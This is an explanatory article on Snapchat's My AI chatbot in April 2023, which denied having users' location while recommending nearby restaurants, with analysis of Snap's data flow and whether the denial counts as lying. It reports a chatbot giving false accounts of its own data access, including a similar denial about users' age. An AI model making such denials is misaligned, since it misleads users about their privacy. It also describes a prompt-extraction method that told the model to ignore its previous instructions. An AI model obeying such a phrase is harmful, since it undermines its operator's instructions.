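# Snapchat's My AI and the false denial of location access, April 2023

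## What users saw in April 2023

In April 2023 My AI, the chatbot inside the messaging app Snapchat, told users that it had no access to their location and then recommended places near them. Screenshots of these exchanges spread on Twitter within hours. Snap, Snapchat's maker, responded that the chatbot used location only if the user had already given Snapchat access to it. Press coverage tended not to distinguish between what location data the system had, what the chatbot told users about it, and what Snap had disclosed. These can differ, since a company may describe a use of data correctly on its website while its chatbot denies that use to anyone who asks.

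### The app, the chatbot and the map

Snapchat lets people exchange photos, videos and text, which it deletes afterwards by default. It had about 750 million monthly users at the time, according to *Snap’s ‘My AI’ chatbot tells users it doesn’t know their location* (Kahn and Robison, 2023). That article, published by the business magazine Fortune on 21 April, is the fullest news report on the affair. Many users are young. *Snapchat is making its ChatGPT-powered A.I. bot available to all users* (Sternlicht, 2023) reported that 90% of Americans aged 13 to 24 use the app. A paid tier, Snapchat+, cost $3.99 a month and gave subscribers early access to new features.

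My AI appears in the app as a contact. Users message it as they would a friend, and they can name it and design its cartoon avatar. Snap built it on language models from OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT. A language model is a program, trained on large amounts of text, that produces a reply from the text it receives. Snap places hidden instructions (a system prompt) before the user's message to guide the model's tone and limit its answers, and it can also add facts about the user.

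Snap began considering a feature like My AI in January 2023. It launched the chatbot for Snapchat+ subscribers on 27 February and opened it to all UK users on 19 April. These dates come from the *Decision of the Information Commissioner* (2024), which the UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), issued after investigating whether Snap had properly assessed the chatbot's risks. A shorter ICO statement (2024) gives 19 April as the date for all Snapchat users. Between the two launches, about 35.5% of My AI's daily users were aged 13 to 17, according to figures Snap gave the regulator.

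*Say Hi to My AI* (2023), Snap's launch announcement, called the chatbot experimental and warned that it was "prone to hallucination", the usual term for a language model's fluent but false statements. *SPS 2023* (2023), Snap's April announcement, still described My AI as far from perfect, but it also advertised several new features, including place recommendations from Snap Map. So a user who asked for a nearby restaurant on 19 April was using the chatbot as Snap had suggested that day. It was odd, then, that the chatbot denied having access to the user's location before recommending a place nearby.

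Snap Map, Snapchat's map, shows restaurants, shops and other places and, if the user chooses, the positions of friends. Users have been able to share their own position on it since 2017. Snap (2022) describes this sharing as off by default and limited to friends the user has picked. Users can also turn on Ghost Mode to hide their position from friends.

Ghost Mode does not hide that position from Snapchat itself. Snapchat's access depends on the location permission, the phone setting that lets the app read the device's location. The ICO found that the app asks for this permission when a user first opens it, and asks again from time to time if the user has refused. Someone can therefore be invisible to every friend on Snap Map while the app still reads the phone's position. This helps explain several of the angriest posts in April 2023.

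### The exchange

On 19 April, the day of My AI's general release, Twitter user @rewolfe27 posted the screenshots that drew attention to the false denial. *Snapchat AI*, an entry in the internet culture encyclopedia Know Your Meme, records the user's two questions. The user first asked, "Do you have access to my location?" My AI answered that it did not. Later in the chat, the user asked, "Where's the closest McDonald's?" My AI named one nearby.

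EM360Tech, a technology news site, reported the rest of the conversation. When the user pointed out the contradiction, My AI replied that the user had supplied the location in an earlier search for a McDonald's. The user said this was untrue. My AI then apologized, repeated that it had no access to the user's location, and said it therefore could not tell the user where the closest McDonald's was, although it had just done so. @rewolfe27 posted the screenshots with the comment "This Snapchat AI just tried to gaslight me".

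When Kahn and Robison reported on the post in Fortune two days later, it had more than 1 million views, close to 57,000 likes and 5,000 retweets. Know Your Meme counted roughly 146,100 likes after five days, which suggests that most of the post's audience found it after the press had picked the story up. Other users posted similar conversations. @benjaminpoll posted one on the same day that drew about 7,500 likes, and @queercryptoid asked My AI on 20 April for the nearest McDonald's and the nearest Little Caesars, a pizza chain.

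Screenshots alone are weak evidence because anyone can crop or fake them, but Kahn and Robison reproduced similar exchanges themselves. They did not publish the number of attempts. They also reported the experience of David An, a software developer and mathematics student at the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign, who was examining the chatbot's hidden instructions. Whenever An asked My AI whether it knew his location, it replied, "I do not have access to your location information", and invited him to share his location so that it could help with recommendations. Scripps News' *Snapchat launches new AI chatbot* quoted a posted conversation (possibly the @rewolfe27 one again) with almost identical wording, in which the user got an address for the restaurant.

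More than one user saw the false denial, but My AI was not consistent, and some accounts differ from the standard one. In the Cornell student newspaper, Garcia Demetropolis's *'My AI' Chatbot Raises Concerns* quoted a student who had seen the reverse order, in which the chatbot first gave a user's location and then denied knowing it when the user asked how it knew. The data-privacy publication CPO Magazine described My AI naming users' cities or states at random. Alex Cooney, who runs the Irish child-safety group CyberSafeKids, had heard that children who asked questions about places sometimes got the right answer and sometimes "I don't know where you are", according to RTÉ's *Concerns over Snapchat's AI chatbot*. These reports are second-hand and give no rates. It is unknown how often My AI, when asked, denied having a location that it had.

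### Snap's first reply

Snap first responded publicly in Fortune's article of 21 April. A spokesperson told Kahn and Robison that if a user has given Snapchat permission to use location data, "My AI may be able to provide location-based responses". The spokesperson also called My AI "an experimental chatbot that learns over time and can occasionally produce incorrect answers", and asked users to report wrong answers through the app.

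The first of these statements amounts to a concession that location was available for users who had granted the permission, and that the chatbot's denial to them was wrong. The second attributes the denial to the general unreliability of such systems, which is less convincing. "Occasionally" doesn't fit an answer that An got every time he asked and that reporters could reproduce. A language model's random mistakes tend to vary between attempts, but this one recurred in nearly the same words. That suggests a consistent cause, either in how Snap had set up the chatbot or in how the underlying model tended to respond to questions about itself. The spokesperson offered no such cause, and Fortune's reporters looked for it in the hidden instructions.

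### Why the story spread

In April 2023, Snap added My AI to users' chat tabs without asking them and pinned it above all their conversations with people. BGR's *You Have To Pay To Get Rid Of Snapchat's New My AI* noted that users had to pay to remove a chatbot that had been available only to paying users in February. Better Internet for Kids' *ChatGPT now also on Snapchat*, a page on an EU-backed child-safety site, reported that users had found a workaround. One user quoted in Creative Bloq's *The new Snapchat My AI tool is seriously creeping users out* complained that every other feature in the app was opt-in.

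The anger showed up in the app stores. Social Media Today passed on figures from Sensor Tower, a firm that tracks apps, which TechCrunch had first reported:

| US App Store reviews of Snapchat | January to March 2023 | The week after the general release |
|---|---|---|
| Average rating (out of 5) | 3.05 | 1.67 |
| Share of one-star reviews | 35% | 75% |

EM360Tech, also citing Sensor Tower, gives the same 75% figure but an average rating of 1.57. Five-star reviews rose as well, so some users liked My AI. Tubefilter (2023) reported that a second tracking firm, Apptopia, found "AI" 2,973 times in a week of reviews, more often than any other keyword.

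None of the reviewers Tubefilter quotes mentions location. One asks why they can't block the chatbot, another objects to having AI on Snapchat at all, and a third calls the feature stupid and resents being unable to delete it. The ratings are therefore poor evidence of how users reacted to the location affair, but they do show that users were already annoyed with My AI and had little reason to read a false statement about location charitably.

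### Claims that location sharing was off

Some users went further than @rewolfe27 and said that My AI had located them even though they had switched location sharing off. There is little evidence for this, but if true, it would be much more serious than a false denial because it would contradict Snap's whole defence.

Creative Bloq reported as fact that Twitter was full of cases in which My AI made local recommendations to people who had disabled location services. It reproduces two posts as evidence. The first, from @benjaminpoll, describes the chatbot backing away from its denial, and its text does not mention the phone's settings. In the second, a user says that My AI told them their location, and that when they went to turn on Ghost Mode, it was already on. But Ghost Mode controls what friends see. Garcia Demetropolis explained to Cornell's students that if a user shares location with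 Snapchat, My AI receives the city or region they are in, whether or not Ghost Mode is on. The second post is therefore what one would expect if Snap's account was correct.

Someone could also have switched sharing off, tested the chatbot and honestly reported that it still knew their location. Snap said on 26 April that My AI might take a while to register the change, and The Washington Times (2023) noted that the company did not specify how long. A test made a minute after changing the setting would prove little. Even when a user refuses the permission, Snapchat can sometimes infer a country or city from an IP address, the number that identifies a device's internet connection, according to Snap's privacy page, *Location*. The users' posts cannot show whether My AI ever used such an estimate in its answers.

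Motoring.co.za's *Snapchat insists its AI-powered chatbot is not collecting ‘new location information’* (2023) mentions wilder claims from users who believed that My AI was "secretly" tracking their movements or had changed their settings by turning on Ghost Mode. Ghost Mode makes a user harder to find, so a tracking program would have little reason to turn it on. It seems more likely that users who found it on had turned it on themselves and forgotten.

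None of this proves that every such user was mistaken. Proving that a user was right would require a record showing that the location permission had been off for some time before the conversation, the conversation itself, and some reason to think that the user had not typed in a place name earlier. The posts that the press reproduced provide much less than this. The evidence that My AI falsely denied having location access is stronger. It consists of published conversations, the reporters' own trials, and Snap's acknowledgement that the chatbot could use location where users had allowed it.

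### The new answers

On 26 April, a week after the general release, Snap published a post about My AI and location, *An Explainer* (2023). Most of it argues that users had already agreed to share their location, but it also states in one sentence that Snap had changed the chatbot to make clear to users whether it knew where they were. Snap did not describe the updates, which could have been new hidden instructions or something else. Four days later, RTÉ carried a further statement in which Snap acknowledged that the matter had "caused confusion". The same article included Cooney's mixed reports from children, but she did not say whether those conversations took place before or after the update.

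Evidence from outside Snap that the answers had changed comes from a note on Twitter. Under a programme first known as Birdwatch, Twitter users can write short notes that add context to other people's posts, and they can rate one another's notes. Birdwatch Archive's *Birdwatch Note Rating* (2023) preserves a note on a post showing one of the My AI conversations. Another user rated the note helpful on 13 May. According to the note, the screenshots showed how the chatbot had "formerly" responded. My AI would still name the closest restaurants, but users who asked about their own location now got a long explanation of how it used location data. This is one anonymous person's report, though it agrees with what Snap had announced and links to Snap's support page on the subject. If it is right, Snap kept the recommendations and removed the denial. On its current privacy page, Snap goes further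 than it did in the April update and tells users that My AI may mention their general location, such as their city, in its responses.

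## How the location reached the chatbot

Snap may hold a user's location on its own servers without including it in the text it sends to the language model behind My AI. The model could draw only on its training and on that text, so a stored location could affect a reply only if the text contained the location or something derived from it. Even then, the model might not use it.

My AI's usual denial was "I do not have access to your location information". This was false if the text given to the model named the user's city. If Snap had the location but left it out of that text, the denial would have been true of the model but still misleading to users who took "I" to mean Snapchat.

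### From the phone to OpenAI

The ICO's decision gives the fullest account of how a user's location reached My AI. It relies on what Snap told the regulator in July and November 2023. If the user has granted the location permission, Snap reduces the phone's precise position to the city or region the user is in when they send a message. Snap calls this "non-granular" geolocation.

Snap then sends the city to OpenAI together with the user's message. It also sends the user's earlier messages, an indication of whether the user is aged 13 to 17, and Snap's guidelines for how the chatbot should behave. OpenAI's model produces a reply from all of this. Snap checks the reply against a list of terms and shows the user an error message if the reply contains any of them. By November 2023 Snap was also sending "Memories", which are short summaries of the user's past conversations with My AI.

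Snap gave this account months after the affair, so it does not prove that the system worked the same way in April. But Snap had planned to use location from the start. UK law requires a company to write an impact assessment, an analysis of the risks to people's data, before it begins high-risk processing. Snap's first four assessments of My AI all included the example of a user who wants the best Mexican food in town and gets local recommendations based partly on their city. The earliest is dated 24 February 2023, three days before subscribers got the chatbot. These assessments describe only what Snap planned. The evidence for what the model received in April comes mainly from the chatbot's hidden instructions.

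### The hidden instructions

David An, the student whose tests Fortune reported, got My AI to reveal some of these instructions. According to Kahn and Robison, the instructions gave the model the user's city and local time. The instructions also included the line "Do not mention the user's current location unless it's particularly relevant to the dialogue." Other instructions were to act as a "kind, smart, and creative friend", keep most answers to a sentence or two, and use emojis sparingly.

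A longer version circulated online. Thompson (2023), in *The Snapchat My AI prompt*, reproduces a transcript of about 478 words and thanks Reddit and Twitter for it. The transcript contains the lines that Fortune described and, near the end, a sentence that begins "Your friend is located in" and gives a place, a date and a time.

This transcript is second-hand, and parts of it look doubtful. A language model reciting its instructions can run past the end of them and invent more in the same style. The second half of the transcript is largely generic advice in lines beginning "If your friend", and one line breaks off mid-sentence just before the location line. Somebody may have joined two outputs there. The transcript also has a placeholder in place of the city. A correct city would have been good evidence that the location line was real, because a model with no location in its text could only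 have guessed it.

The location line is still more credible than the advice around it. Fortune's account of An's findings agrees with it, except that Fortune mentions local time and the transcript has UTC, the world's reference time. This agreement is limited evidence, since the people who posted the transcript could have copied from An. The ICO's account is stronger evidence because it is based on Snap's own letters and documents. The ICO also reported that Snap sent the city and the guidelines to OpenAI with the user's message. It is reasonable to conclude that the model received the city of users who had granted the permission, though the exact wording around it is less certain.

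In the line Fortune quoted, Snap only instructed the model not to bring up a user's location without a reason. That is weaker than Kahn and Robison's description, which was that Snap "seems to have instructed" the chatbot to tell users it had no access to their location. A user who asks "Do you know where I am?" has surely given the model a reason, so a model that answered with the name of the city would have been following the instruction. Snap may have written another instruction that required a denial, but neither Fortune's article nor the longer transcript contains one.

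Another line in the transcript, an instruction never to say that the model can do something it can't, might have contributed to the denial. If the model treated finding users as something it couldn't do, this instruction would have made a denial more likely. That is speculation, and it depends on the line being genuine.

### A worked example

The table reconstructs the text the model would receive when a user in Columbus, Ohio, who has granted the location permission opens a new chat with My AI. Its contents are based on the sources, but the wording, the order and the user are made up.

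| Part of the text | Reconstructed content | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Guidelines | Be a kind, smart and creative friend. Keep answers short. Don't mention the user's location unless it is relevant. | Kahn and Robison; Thompson |
| Location and time | Your friend is in Columbus, Ohio, where it is 6 p.m. | Kahn and Robison; Thompson; ICO (city only) |
| Age group | The user is not aged 13 to 17. | ICO |
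| Earlier messages | None yet. | ICO |
| New message | Either "Do you know where I am?" or "Where is the nearest McDonald's?" | Invented for the example |

The two cases differ only in the last row, and the text includes Columbus both times. When the user asks about McDonald's, the city's name is the most useful part of the text, so the chatbot is likely to recommend a restaurant in Columbus. The guidelines allow this because the location is now relevant.

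When the user asks "Do you know where I am?", the model could use the same line, but nothing makes it search its text for a location and report it. It produces words that are likely to follow the text as a whole, and the familiar answer to questions about what a chatbot can see is that it has no access to such things. That answer would have been correct for most chatbots built on the same models, because nobody had given them the user's location. The model may have learned this denial in training and repeated it in an app where it was no longer true.

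This explanation is an inference. Different users got the denial in almost the same words, which fits the explanation but would fit an undisclosed instruction equally well. One could test it by giving the same OpenAI model the location line without Snap's guidelines and asking where the user is. If the model still produced the denial, Snap's guidelines would not be needed to explain it. Snap's update of 26 April doesn't show which explanation is right, since a new instruction could either override a habit from training or replace a bad instruction.

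EM360Tech reported that My AI claimed @rewolfe27 had supplied the location earlier. The known instructions did not include where the city had come from. The model could have produced this claim, and the renewed denial that followed, simply because each was a plausible reply to the user's last message. My AI's statements about its data are therefore poor evidence for either Snap or its accusers.

### City-level location and the nearest branch

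The example leaves a difficulty. "Columbus" is enough to recommend a McDonald's in Columbus, but it is not enough to find the nearest one.

If Snap sends only the name of the user's city, the model can't reliably identify the nearest McDonald's. In a city with two branches 18 km apart, for example, one user might be 1 km from the northern branch and another 1 km from the southern one. The model would receive the same text for both users, even though they need different answers. In a city with ten branches, each the nearest for a tenth of the users, a model that always named the same branch would be right one time in ten.

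Distances are even harder to get right from the city's name alone. If the model gives 1 km as the distance to a branch in the exact centre of this city, and users are spread evenly over the city, the answer is correct to within 0.5 km for only 2% of them. In a small town with a single McDonald's, the town's name is enough to identify the branch, and the model could have learned the address in training, so a correct answer there shows very little. Repeated correct answers from different parts of a large city would show that the model had received more than the city's name.

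The how-to site Nerdschalk quotes Snap's support page as saying that Snap shares with My AI only "city-level location and very generalized distances between you and places". Holguin quotes the same words in *Snapchat's My AI chatbot faces backlash over privacy concerns*. If this is accurate, Snap's software compared the user's position with those of nearby places and passed on only a rough result. The precise location would then have influenced the answer without appearing in the text that the model read. Snap also wrote in its post of 26 April that My AI could use "Snapchat's knowledge of where you are and the places around you".

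Snap can match a phone's position to named places. It documents a service for developers of Lenses, its camera effects, that takes a phone's latitude and longitude and returns the names of nearby places. Developers can then look up the places' addresses and opening hours. The documentation isn't about My AI, and the service searches only within 100 metres, so it could not by itself have found a restaurant 1 km away.

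The generalized distances are hard to reconcile with what Snap told the UK regulator. The ICO's lists of the data that Snap sends to OpenAI include the user's city but no nearby places or distances. Snap also stated in its November assessment that, for My AI, it processes only the user's city or region and not the precise location. But calculating even a rough distance between a user and a restaurant requires a more precise location than a city. Snap may have counted that calculation as part of Snap Map, or it may have stopped supplying distances by November. The published documents do not explain the discrepancy.

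It matters because a distance can reveal a lot about where someone is. In the 20 km city, knowing that someone is within 500 metres of a particular restaurant narrows their position to one four-hundredth of the city's area. "City-level" would poorly describe an answer that gave both the restaurant and the distance.

The other possibility is that the model guessed. Nerdschalk's *How Does Snapchat My AI Know Where I Live?* reported that users had until recently been able to get My AI to state exact distances quite easily, and that Snap appeared to be stopping this. An exact figure might have come from Snap's data, but a language model can also write "0.4 miles" without any data. Checking the figures against a map would have helped to distinguish the two, but the article reports no such check. The address that My AI gave in the conversation Scripps News described is also inconclusive, since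 the address of a McDonald's could have come from the model's training data, without any information about which one was nearest.

Place data from Snap better explains most of the good recommendations. Snap had advertised recommendations from Snap Map, and its support page described the distances. Some of the answers may still have been guesses.

### When users thought that sharing was off

Some users said that My AI had located them with location sharing turned off. This could have happened, or seemed to happen, in at least four ways without Snap reading the phone's precise location against the user's wishes.

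The evidence is strongest for Ghost Mode. In a legal complaint against Snap, the Utah Division of Consumer Protection (2025) quotes a Snap help page as saying that My AI receives the location of users who share it with Snapchat "even in Ghost Mode". The complaint is adversarial, but here it relies on Snap's own words. Shiny Shiny's *Privacy concerns over Snapchat's 'My AI' feature* (2023) reports a small test with a consistent result. Testers from the privacy site VPNOverview left Ghost Mode on but told My AI that they had turned it off, and My AI gave their correct location. It had also falsely told them that Ghost Mode would keep their location from it.

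Users could easily confuse Ghost Mode with the location permission, and some did. The online magazine DESIblitz made the same mistake when it told readers that they could give Snap access to their location by disabling Ghost Mode. Nerdschalk found that users had to have location sharing on before they could turn on Ghost Mode. If so, anyone who had just turned on Ghost Mode to hide from My AI was still sharing their location with Snapchat.

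The delay that Snap acknowledged could explain reports from people who really had withdrawn the permission. Snap didn't say what caused it, but one possible reason is that Snap sends earlier messages with each new one. If My AI had already named the user's city and the user had repeated it, the city could stay in the text after the permission was gone. Snap's *Privacy by Product* also states that the company stores GPS locations "for a while". A user could test for a delay by clearing the conversation, leaving the permission off for a few days and asking again. If My AI still gave the right city, a short delay would no longer be a good explanation.

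Snap could also have estimated the city from the user's IP address. The ICO lists the address, together with a region and city, among the data Snap collects when someone uses My AI, so Snap had a possible source for the city even when a user had refused location access. No direct evidence shows that Snap included this city in the text it gave the model. The ICO doesn't list the IP address among the data sent to OpenAI, and Snap told the ICO that it shares the city only for users who have granted location access.

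A VPN makes a connection appear to come from somewhere else, so it could help test whether My AI was using the IP address. If My AI named the VPN's city when the location permission was off, it probably was. VPNOverview recommended VPNs as protection against this kind of tracking, though it has an interest in making them look necessary. Shiny Shiny describes no such test. The testers did switch off location services and ask My AI for good places to eat nearby, which is the more important experiment, but the article leaves out what My AI answered.

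The last explanation is a lucky guess. A model without access to a user's location can still name a large city or a chain with branches almost everywhere, and it will sometimes be right. People are much more likely to post a correct guess than a wrong one, so a handful of correct guesses on Twitter is weak evidence of how often My AI was right. Guessing becomes implausible if the chatbot repeatedly names a user's small town when the user hasn't mentioned it.

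## Whether the false denial was a lie

@rewolfe27 accused My AI of gaslighting, and Kahn and Robison wrote of the chatbot's "seeming duplicity". Neither set out an argument, but the reasoning behind such charges seems to be this:

1. My AI said that it had no access to the user's location.
2. The text that the model received named the user's city.
3. My AI used the city to recommend a restaurant.
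4. So My AI knew where the user was when it said that it didn't.
5. Anyone who says something while knowing it to be false is lying.
6. So My AI lied.

Premises 1 and 2 are well supported for users who had granted the location permission. Premise 3 is likely, though some of the recommendations may have been guesses. Step 4 is harder to accept because it assumes that a language model knows whatever its text contains. Premise 5 is false as stated, since actors and people telling jokes say things they know to be false without lying.

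### Lying and its relatives

Philosophers have no agreed definition of lying, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008). Under the traditional definition, a person lies if they make a statement to someone else, believe the statement is false, and intend the other person to believe it.

A false statement is therefore not enough for a lie. Someone who gives the wrong train time because their timetable is out of date isn't lying. On the traditional definition, a lie need not even be false. The encyclopedia's example is Sartre's story *The Wall*, in which a prisoner tells his interrogators that a comrade is hiding in the cemetery. He believes the comrade is elsewhere, but the man turns out to be there. The prisoner still lied, because he believed his statement was false. Screenshots are therefore weak evidence that My AI lied, since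 they show only what it said.

Deception, on the traditional definition, means intentionally causing someone to have a belief that one knows or thinks is false. It doesn't require a statement, since a person can deceive a thief by packing a suitcase as if for a holiday. It does require success, so a lie that nobody believes isn't deception. Some philosophers use "mislead" for causing a false belief, whether or not anyone meant to. In that sense, a user who asked My AI about location and believed its denial was misled.

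On the traditional definition, withholding information by staying silent is not lying unless the silence is an agreed signal. Philosophers disagree about whether silence can deceive. Roderick Chisholm and Thomas Feehan counted preventing someone from gaining a true belief as deception. Critics reply that this only keeps the person ignorant, and that not knowing the capital of Estonia is different from wrongly believing it is Riga.

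Confabulation is a fluent false account that a speaker gives without checking it against anything. The word comes from the study of memory disorders, in which some patients fill gaps in their memory with stories they believe. Snap meant much the same thing when it warned that My AI was prone to "hallucination".

Suppose a caller asks a hotel receptionist whether a friend is staying there, and the friend is. A receptionist who says "no" just after handing the friend a key is lying. One who says "I can't discuss our guests" is withholding the answer. A third, who says "no" out of habit without checking the register because callers usually have the wrong hotel, is doing something close to confabulating. The caller could not distinguish the first receptionist from the third without knowing what each had seen and thought.

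### Aitken's objection

Mhairi Aitken, who researches AI ethics at the Alan Turing Institute in London, told Kahn and Robison that the talk of lying and gaslighting came from a misunderstanding of how chatbots work. Lying requires intent, she said, and chatbots have none. They put together the words most likely to follow the user's prompt and the words they have already produced.

If lying requires intent and My AI had none, then My AI didn't lie. One way to avoid this conclusion is to drop intent from the definition. Several philosophers discussed in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy have dropped the intent to deceive. They argue, for example, that a frightened witness who gives false testimony is lying, even if the witness doesn't want or expect anyone to believe it.

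This supports the accusation against My AI less than it might seem to, because the witness's beliefs still matter. Roy Sorensen writes that "Lying is just asserting what one does not believe". He presumably had in mind speakers who have beliefs, since otherwise, if machines can assert things at all, a speaking clock would lie whenever it announced the time. So whether My AI lied still depends on whether it had beliefs.

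The encyclopedia also mentions a definition that requires neither belief nor intent, which it credits to a 2004 work by Smith. Under this definition, lying is any behaviour whose function is to misinform others or to keep the truth from them. Whether My AI lied in this sense depends on the function of its denial. If somebody at Snap wrote an instruction so that users would think the chatbot couldn't locate them, the denial's function was to misinform. If the model had picked up the sentence in training, where it was usually true, its function was to tell people correctly what a chatbot couldn't do, and it failed to do so in Snapchat because it was false there.

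Smith's definition is too broad for most purposes, since it also counts withholding information as lying. But by that definition, whether the denial was a lie depends largely on the complete instructions My AI was running on in April 2023, which Snap could publish. Aitken called for companies to be open about such instructions in any case.

She did not excuse Snap either. She said it was "very reasonable to expect" a conversational AI to describe its privacy settings straightforwardly, but added that asking a chatbot does not replace reading an app's privacy statement. The two remarks are compatible, just as drivers can reasonably expect a fuel gauge to work and still be wise to keep an eye on the mileage. A gauge that shows a full tank when the tank is empty is faulty, and My AI's false denial can likewise be called a fault without settling whether the chatbot had intentions.

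### Reading belief from action

The other objection to Aitken is that My AI did have something like beliefs. People ascribe beliefs to animals based on their behavior. A dog that waits by a cupboard has a belief, or something close to it, that its food is inside. By the same standard, a chatbot that recommends a McDonald's in Columbus to a user in Columbus arguably believes that the user is there. The fact that it works by predicting words doesn't refute this, just as a description of neurons wouldn't show that people have no beliefs.

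This reply is somewhat persuasive, but it establishes only a belief that the user was in Columbus. My AI denied having access to the user's location, so to lie, it would have had to believe that it did have access. A good restaurant recommendation shows only that the city affected the answer. Similarly, someone might sincerely say that they have forgotten an old phone number and then type it without hesitation when given a keypad. Their statement would be false but not a lie, even though the number was in some sense in their head all along.

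Better evidence comes from David An, the student who extracted the hidden instructions. According to Kahn and Robison, he told My AI to ignore its previous instructions and then asked for the first lines of its instruction set. In response, My AI revealed that it had the user's city, although it denied this whenever An asked directly.

That still falls short of showing a lie, because a model can recite a line without recognising that it answers a question. My AI meets the action standard for believing that the user was in a certain city. But the only evidence that it believed its own denial was false is An's result, which may have an innocent explanation.

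The way @rewolfe27's conversation ended also counts against an intent to deceive. My AI repeated that it could not locate the nearest McDonald's while its own recommendation was still on the screen, a contradiction that a competent liar would have avoided. People sometimes tell bald-faced lies, but they generally have a reason. In one of the encyclopedia's examples, a student denies cheating to a dean who already knows the truth, because the dean punishes only students who confess. My AI had nothing obvious to gain from its denial.

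Running the model with and without Snap's guidelines would help find the cause of the denial and could also show whether My AI contradicted itself. If the model named the user's city in 95 of 100 trials without the guidelines but denied having it in 95 of 100 trials with them, it would be contradicting what it otherwise treated as true. If it denied having the city in both sets of trials, a better explanation would be that it was bad at reporting on its own input.

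Even the first result would not prove intent. The test would also have to use the model Snap was using in April 2023, because current models would be a poor substitute. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* record that by February 2026 the company had retired even GPT-4o from ChatGPT, and GPT-4o came out a year after the affair.

### Cases that look alike on a screen

The definitions of lying give different results in situations that a user could not tell apart. In the standard case, the user has granted the permission, the text given to the model names the user's city, and My AI says it has no access to the user's location. The denial is false, but it is a lie only if the model, or somebody acting through it, knew that it was false.

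Suppose that the user has refused the permission and the text contains no location. My AI gives the same denial, which is now true. When the user asks for the nearest McDonald's, it names a street found in many American towns, and the user happens to live near a branch on that street. My AI has confabulated an answer that is right by luck. If anything in the exchange is false, it is the suggestion that My AI had worked out which branch was nearest. The user's screenshots would look just like @rewolfe27's, but anyone who called the denial a lie would be wrong.

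In a third case, one part of Snap's software has the phone's exact position and uses it to find the restaurant, while the language model receives only the city and the restaurant's name. "I do not have access to your location" is then true of the model if "location" means a point on the map, and false if it means a city. Most users would not make this distinction. A bank clerk who says "I don't have your records" while a colleague in the next room reads them and passes notes to the clerk may be speaking accurately, but the bank has still given the customer a false picture. If the clerk intends to mislead the customer, the remark is what philosophers call a palter, a true statement made in order to deceive.

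The Utah Division of Consumer Protection's *Complaint and Jury Demand* describes tests in which investigators used Snapchat accounts registered to minors. When one investigator asked whether My AI remembered the user's age, it replied, "I don't have your age on file", and offered to remember it if the user shared it. Yet Snap had told the US Senate that it programmed My AI "to consider a Snapchatter's age group in its responses", and the ICO found that Snap sent OpenAI an indication of whether the user was aged 13 to 17.

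Utah uses this exchange to show that My AI kept chatting after the user claimed to be 12, below Snapchat's minimum age. Utah does not compare the exchange with the location affair, but the two are very similar. In both, the chatbot denied having personal information and invited the user to supply it, although Snap held the information and apparently gave the model a coarse version of it. If the model had the age group, a straightforward answer would have been that it knew only that the user was a teenager.

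The parallel is imperfect. An age group is not an age, so the denial may have been literally true. The investigator asked what My AI remembered, which could have meant what the user had told it earlier. Snap may also have changed what it sent to OpenAI between the ICO's inquiry and Utah's test. Still, a similar denial about different data makes it less likely that the first came from an instruction specifically about location. The second denial fits better with a general tendency to deny having personal information.

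### Who, if anyone, deceived

People can lie through machines. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of entering false answers at a cash machine, and it also allows for lies to a general audience, such as a false statement in an advertisement. So if a Snap employee had written "Tell users that you can't see their location", knowing that the model could, the employee would have lied to every user who received the denial. Aitken's objection would not apply to the employee, who would have had the intent that the chatbot lacked.

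The instruction that An found, not to mention the location unless it was relevant, was much milder. It has an obvious innocent purpose, because a chatbot that kept mentioning the user's city would be tiresome and rather unnerving. The table compares it with two stricter, made-up instructions and shows how a model following each one might reply when a user in Columbus asks "Do you know where I am?"

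| Instruction | Reply | What the reply is |
|---|---|---|
| Don't mention the location unless it is relevant | "Yes, you're in Columbus." | A true answer |
| Never discuss the location | "I can't talk about that." | Withholding |
| Say that you have no access to the location | "I don't have access to your location." | A lie by the instruction's author, if the author knew that it was false |

Only the last instruction requires the model to say something false. Either of the others could still lead it to do so, because a model that has to be discreet and friendly in a sentence or two may deny something it was only supposed to leave out. Whoever wrote Snap's line could have foreseen this by asking My AI the obvious question, whether it had access to the user's location. Failing to ask it would be careless, but it would not be lying.

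Responsibility is harder to assign within a company. The engineers who put the city into the model's text knew it was there, and testers may have known that the chatbot denied having it. If nobody knew both things, Snap could have issued a false statement to many people without any employee lying. Snap no longer had that excuse by 21 April at the latest, when Fortune published the contradiction alongside Snap's comment. Leaving the denial in place after that would have come close to what Chisholm and Feehan call deception by omission, in which someone allows another person to go on believing something false. Snap announced its change on 26 April. Five days is not long for a fix, so the delay is poor evidence of an intent to deceive. However, subscribers had been using My AI since February, and it is unknown whether any had reported the denial to Snap.

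Snap did have reason to expect a false answer like this. Utah Division of Consumer Protection quotes a March 2023 report in which OpenAI warned that GPT-4 was "not fully reliable" and called for care wherever reliability was important. Reliability seems important when a chatbot answers questions about what it knows of a teenager's whereabouts. Snap gave a similar warning in its own launch notice.

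Utah goes further and attributes the chatbot's statements to the company. When My AI told a test account registered to a 15-year-old "I'm safe to use", the complaint presented this as an assurance from Snap to its users. Whether or not a court agrees, this is a sensible way to think about the location denial. Snap chose the model, wrote the guidelines, gave the chatbot a name and a face, and presented it as a friend. Chisholm and Feehan thought that lying differs from other deception because it breaks faith with the listener. My AI may not have been capable of breaking faith, but Snap had invited users to trust the chatbot. Aitken said that companies should make clear to users that a chatbot doesn't understand what it is saying. Kahn and Robison added that companies may have little commercial incentive to do so, because it could spoil the illusion of talking to a friend.

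### Developers' rules on silence and denial

AI developers have since written rules that distinguish withholding information from denying it. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which sets out how the company's models should behave, includes an example in which hidden instructions forbid the word "delve". If a user asks whether the instructions contain that word, the model should reply that it can't help with that. Answering "yes" would reveal confidential information, and OpenAI rejects "no" because the model "should refuse rather than lie".

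Another example is closer to My AI. A company tells its customer service bot to keep its instructions secret, except for the one against granting refunds, which it may share if asked. The bot declines to show a user its instructions but truthfully answers that it can't give refunds when the user asks. This keeps the wording secret without misinforming the user about what the bot can do. My AI could likewise have confirmed that it had the user's city and kept the rest of its instructions secret.

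OpenAI allows an exception when even refusing to answer a trick question would reveal a secret. The model may then depart from the truth as a last resort, but only if this is strictly necessary to protect information that its instructions explicitly mark as confidential, or if the user is clearly acting in bad faith. The location denial would not qualify, because the known instruction did not mark the city as confidential, and it would be strange to keep users' own whereabouts secret from them.

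In these examples OpenAI uses the word "lie" without settling whether models have beliefs. A model breaks the rule if its reply contradicts the text it received. By that test My AI's denial was a lie, at least for users whose city was in the text. Aitken could fairly object that this changes the meaning of the word. But a developer with access to the full text can apply the test without a theory of mind.

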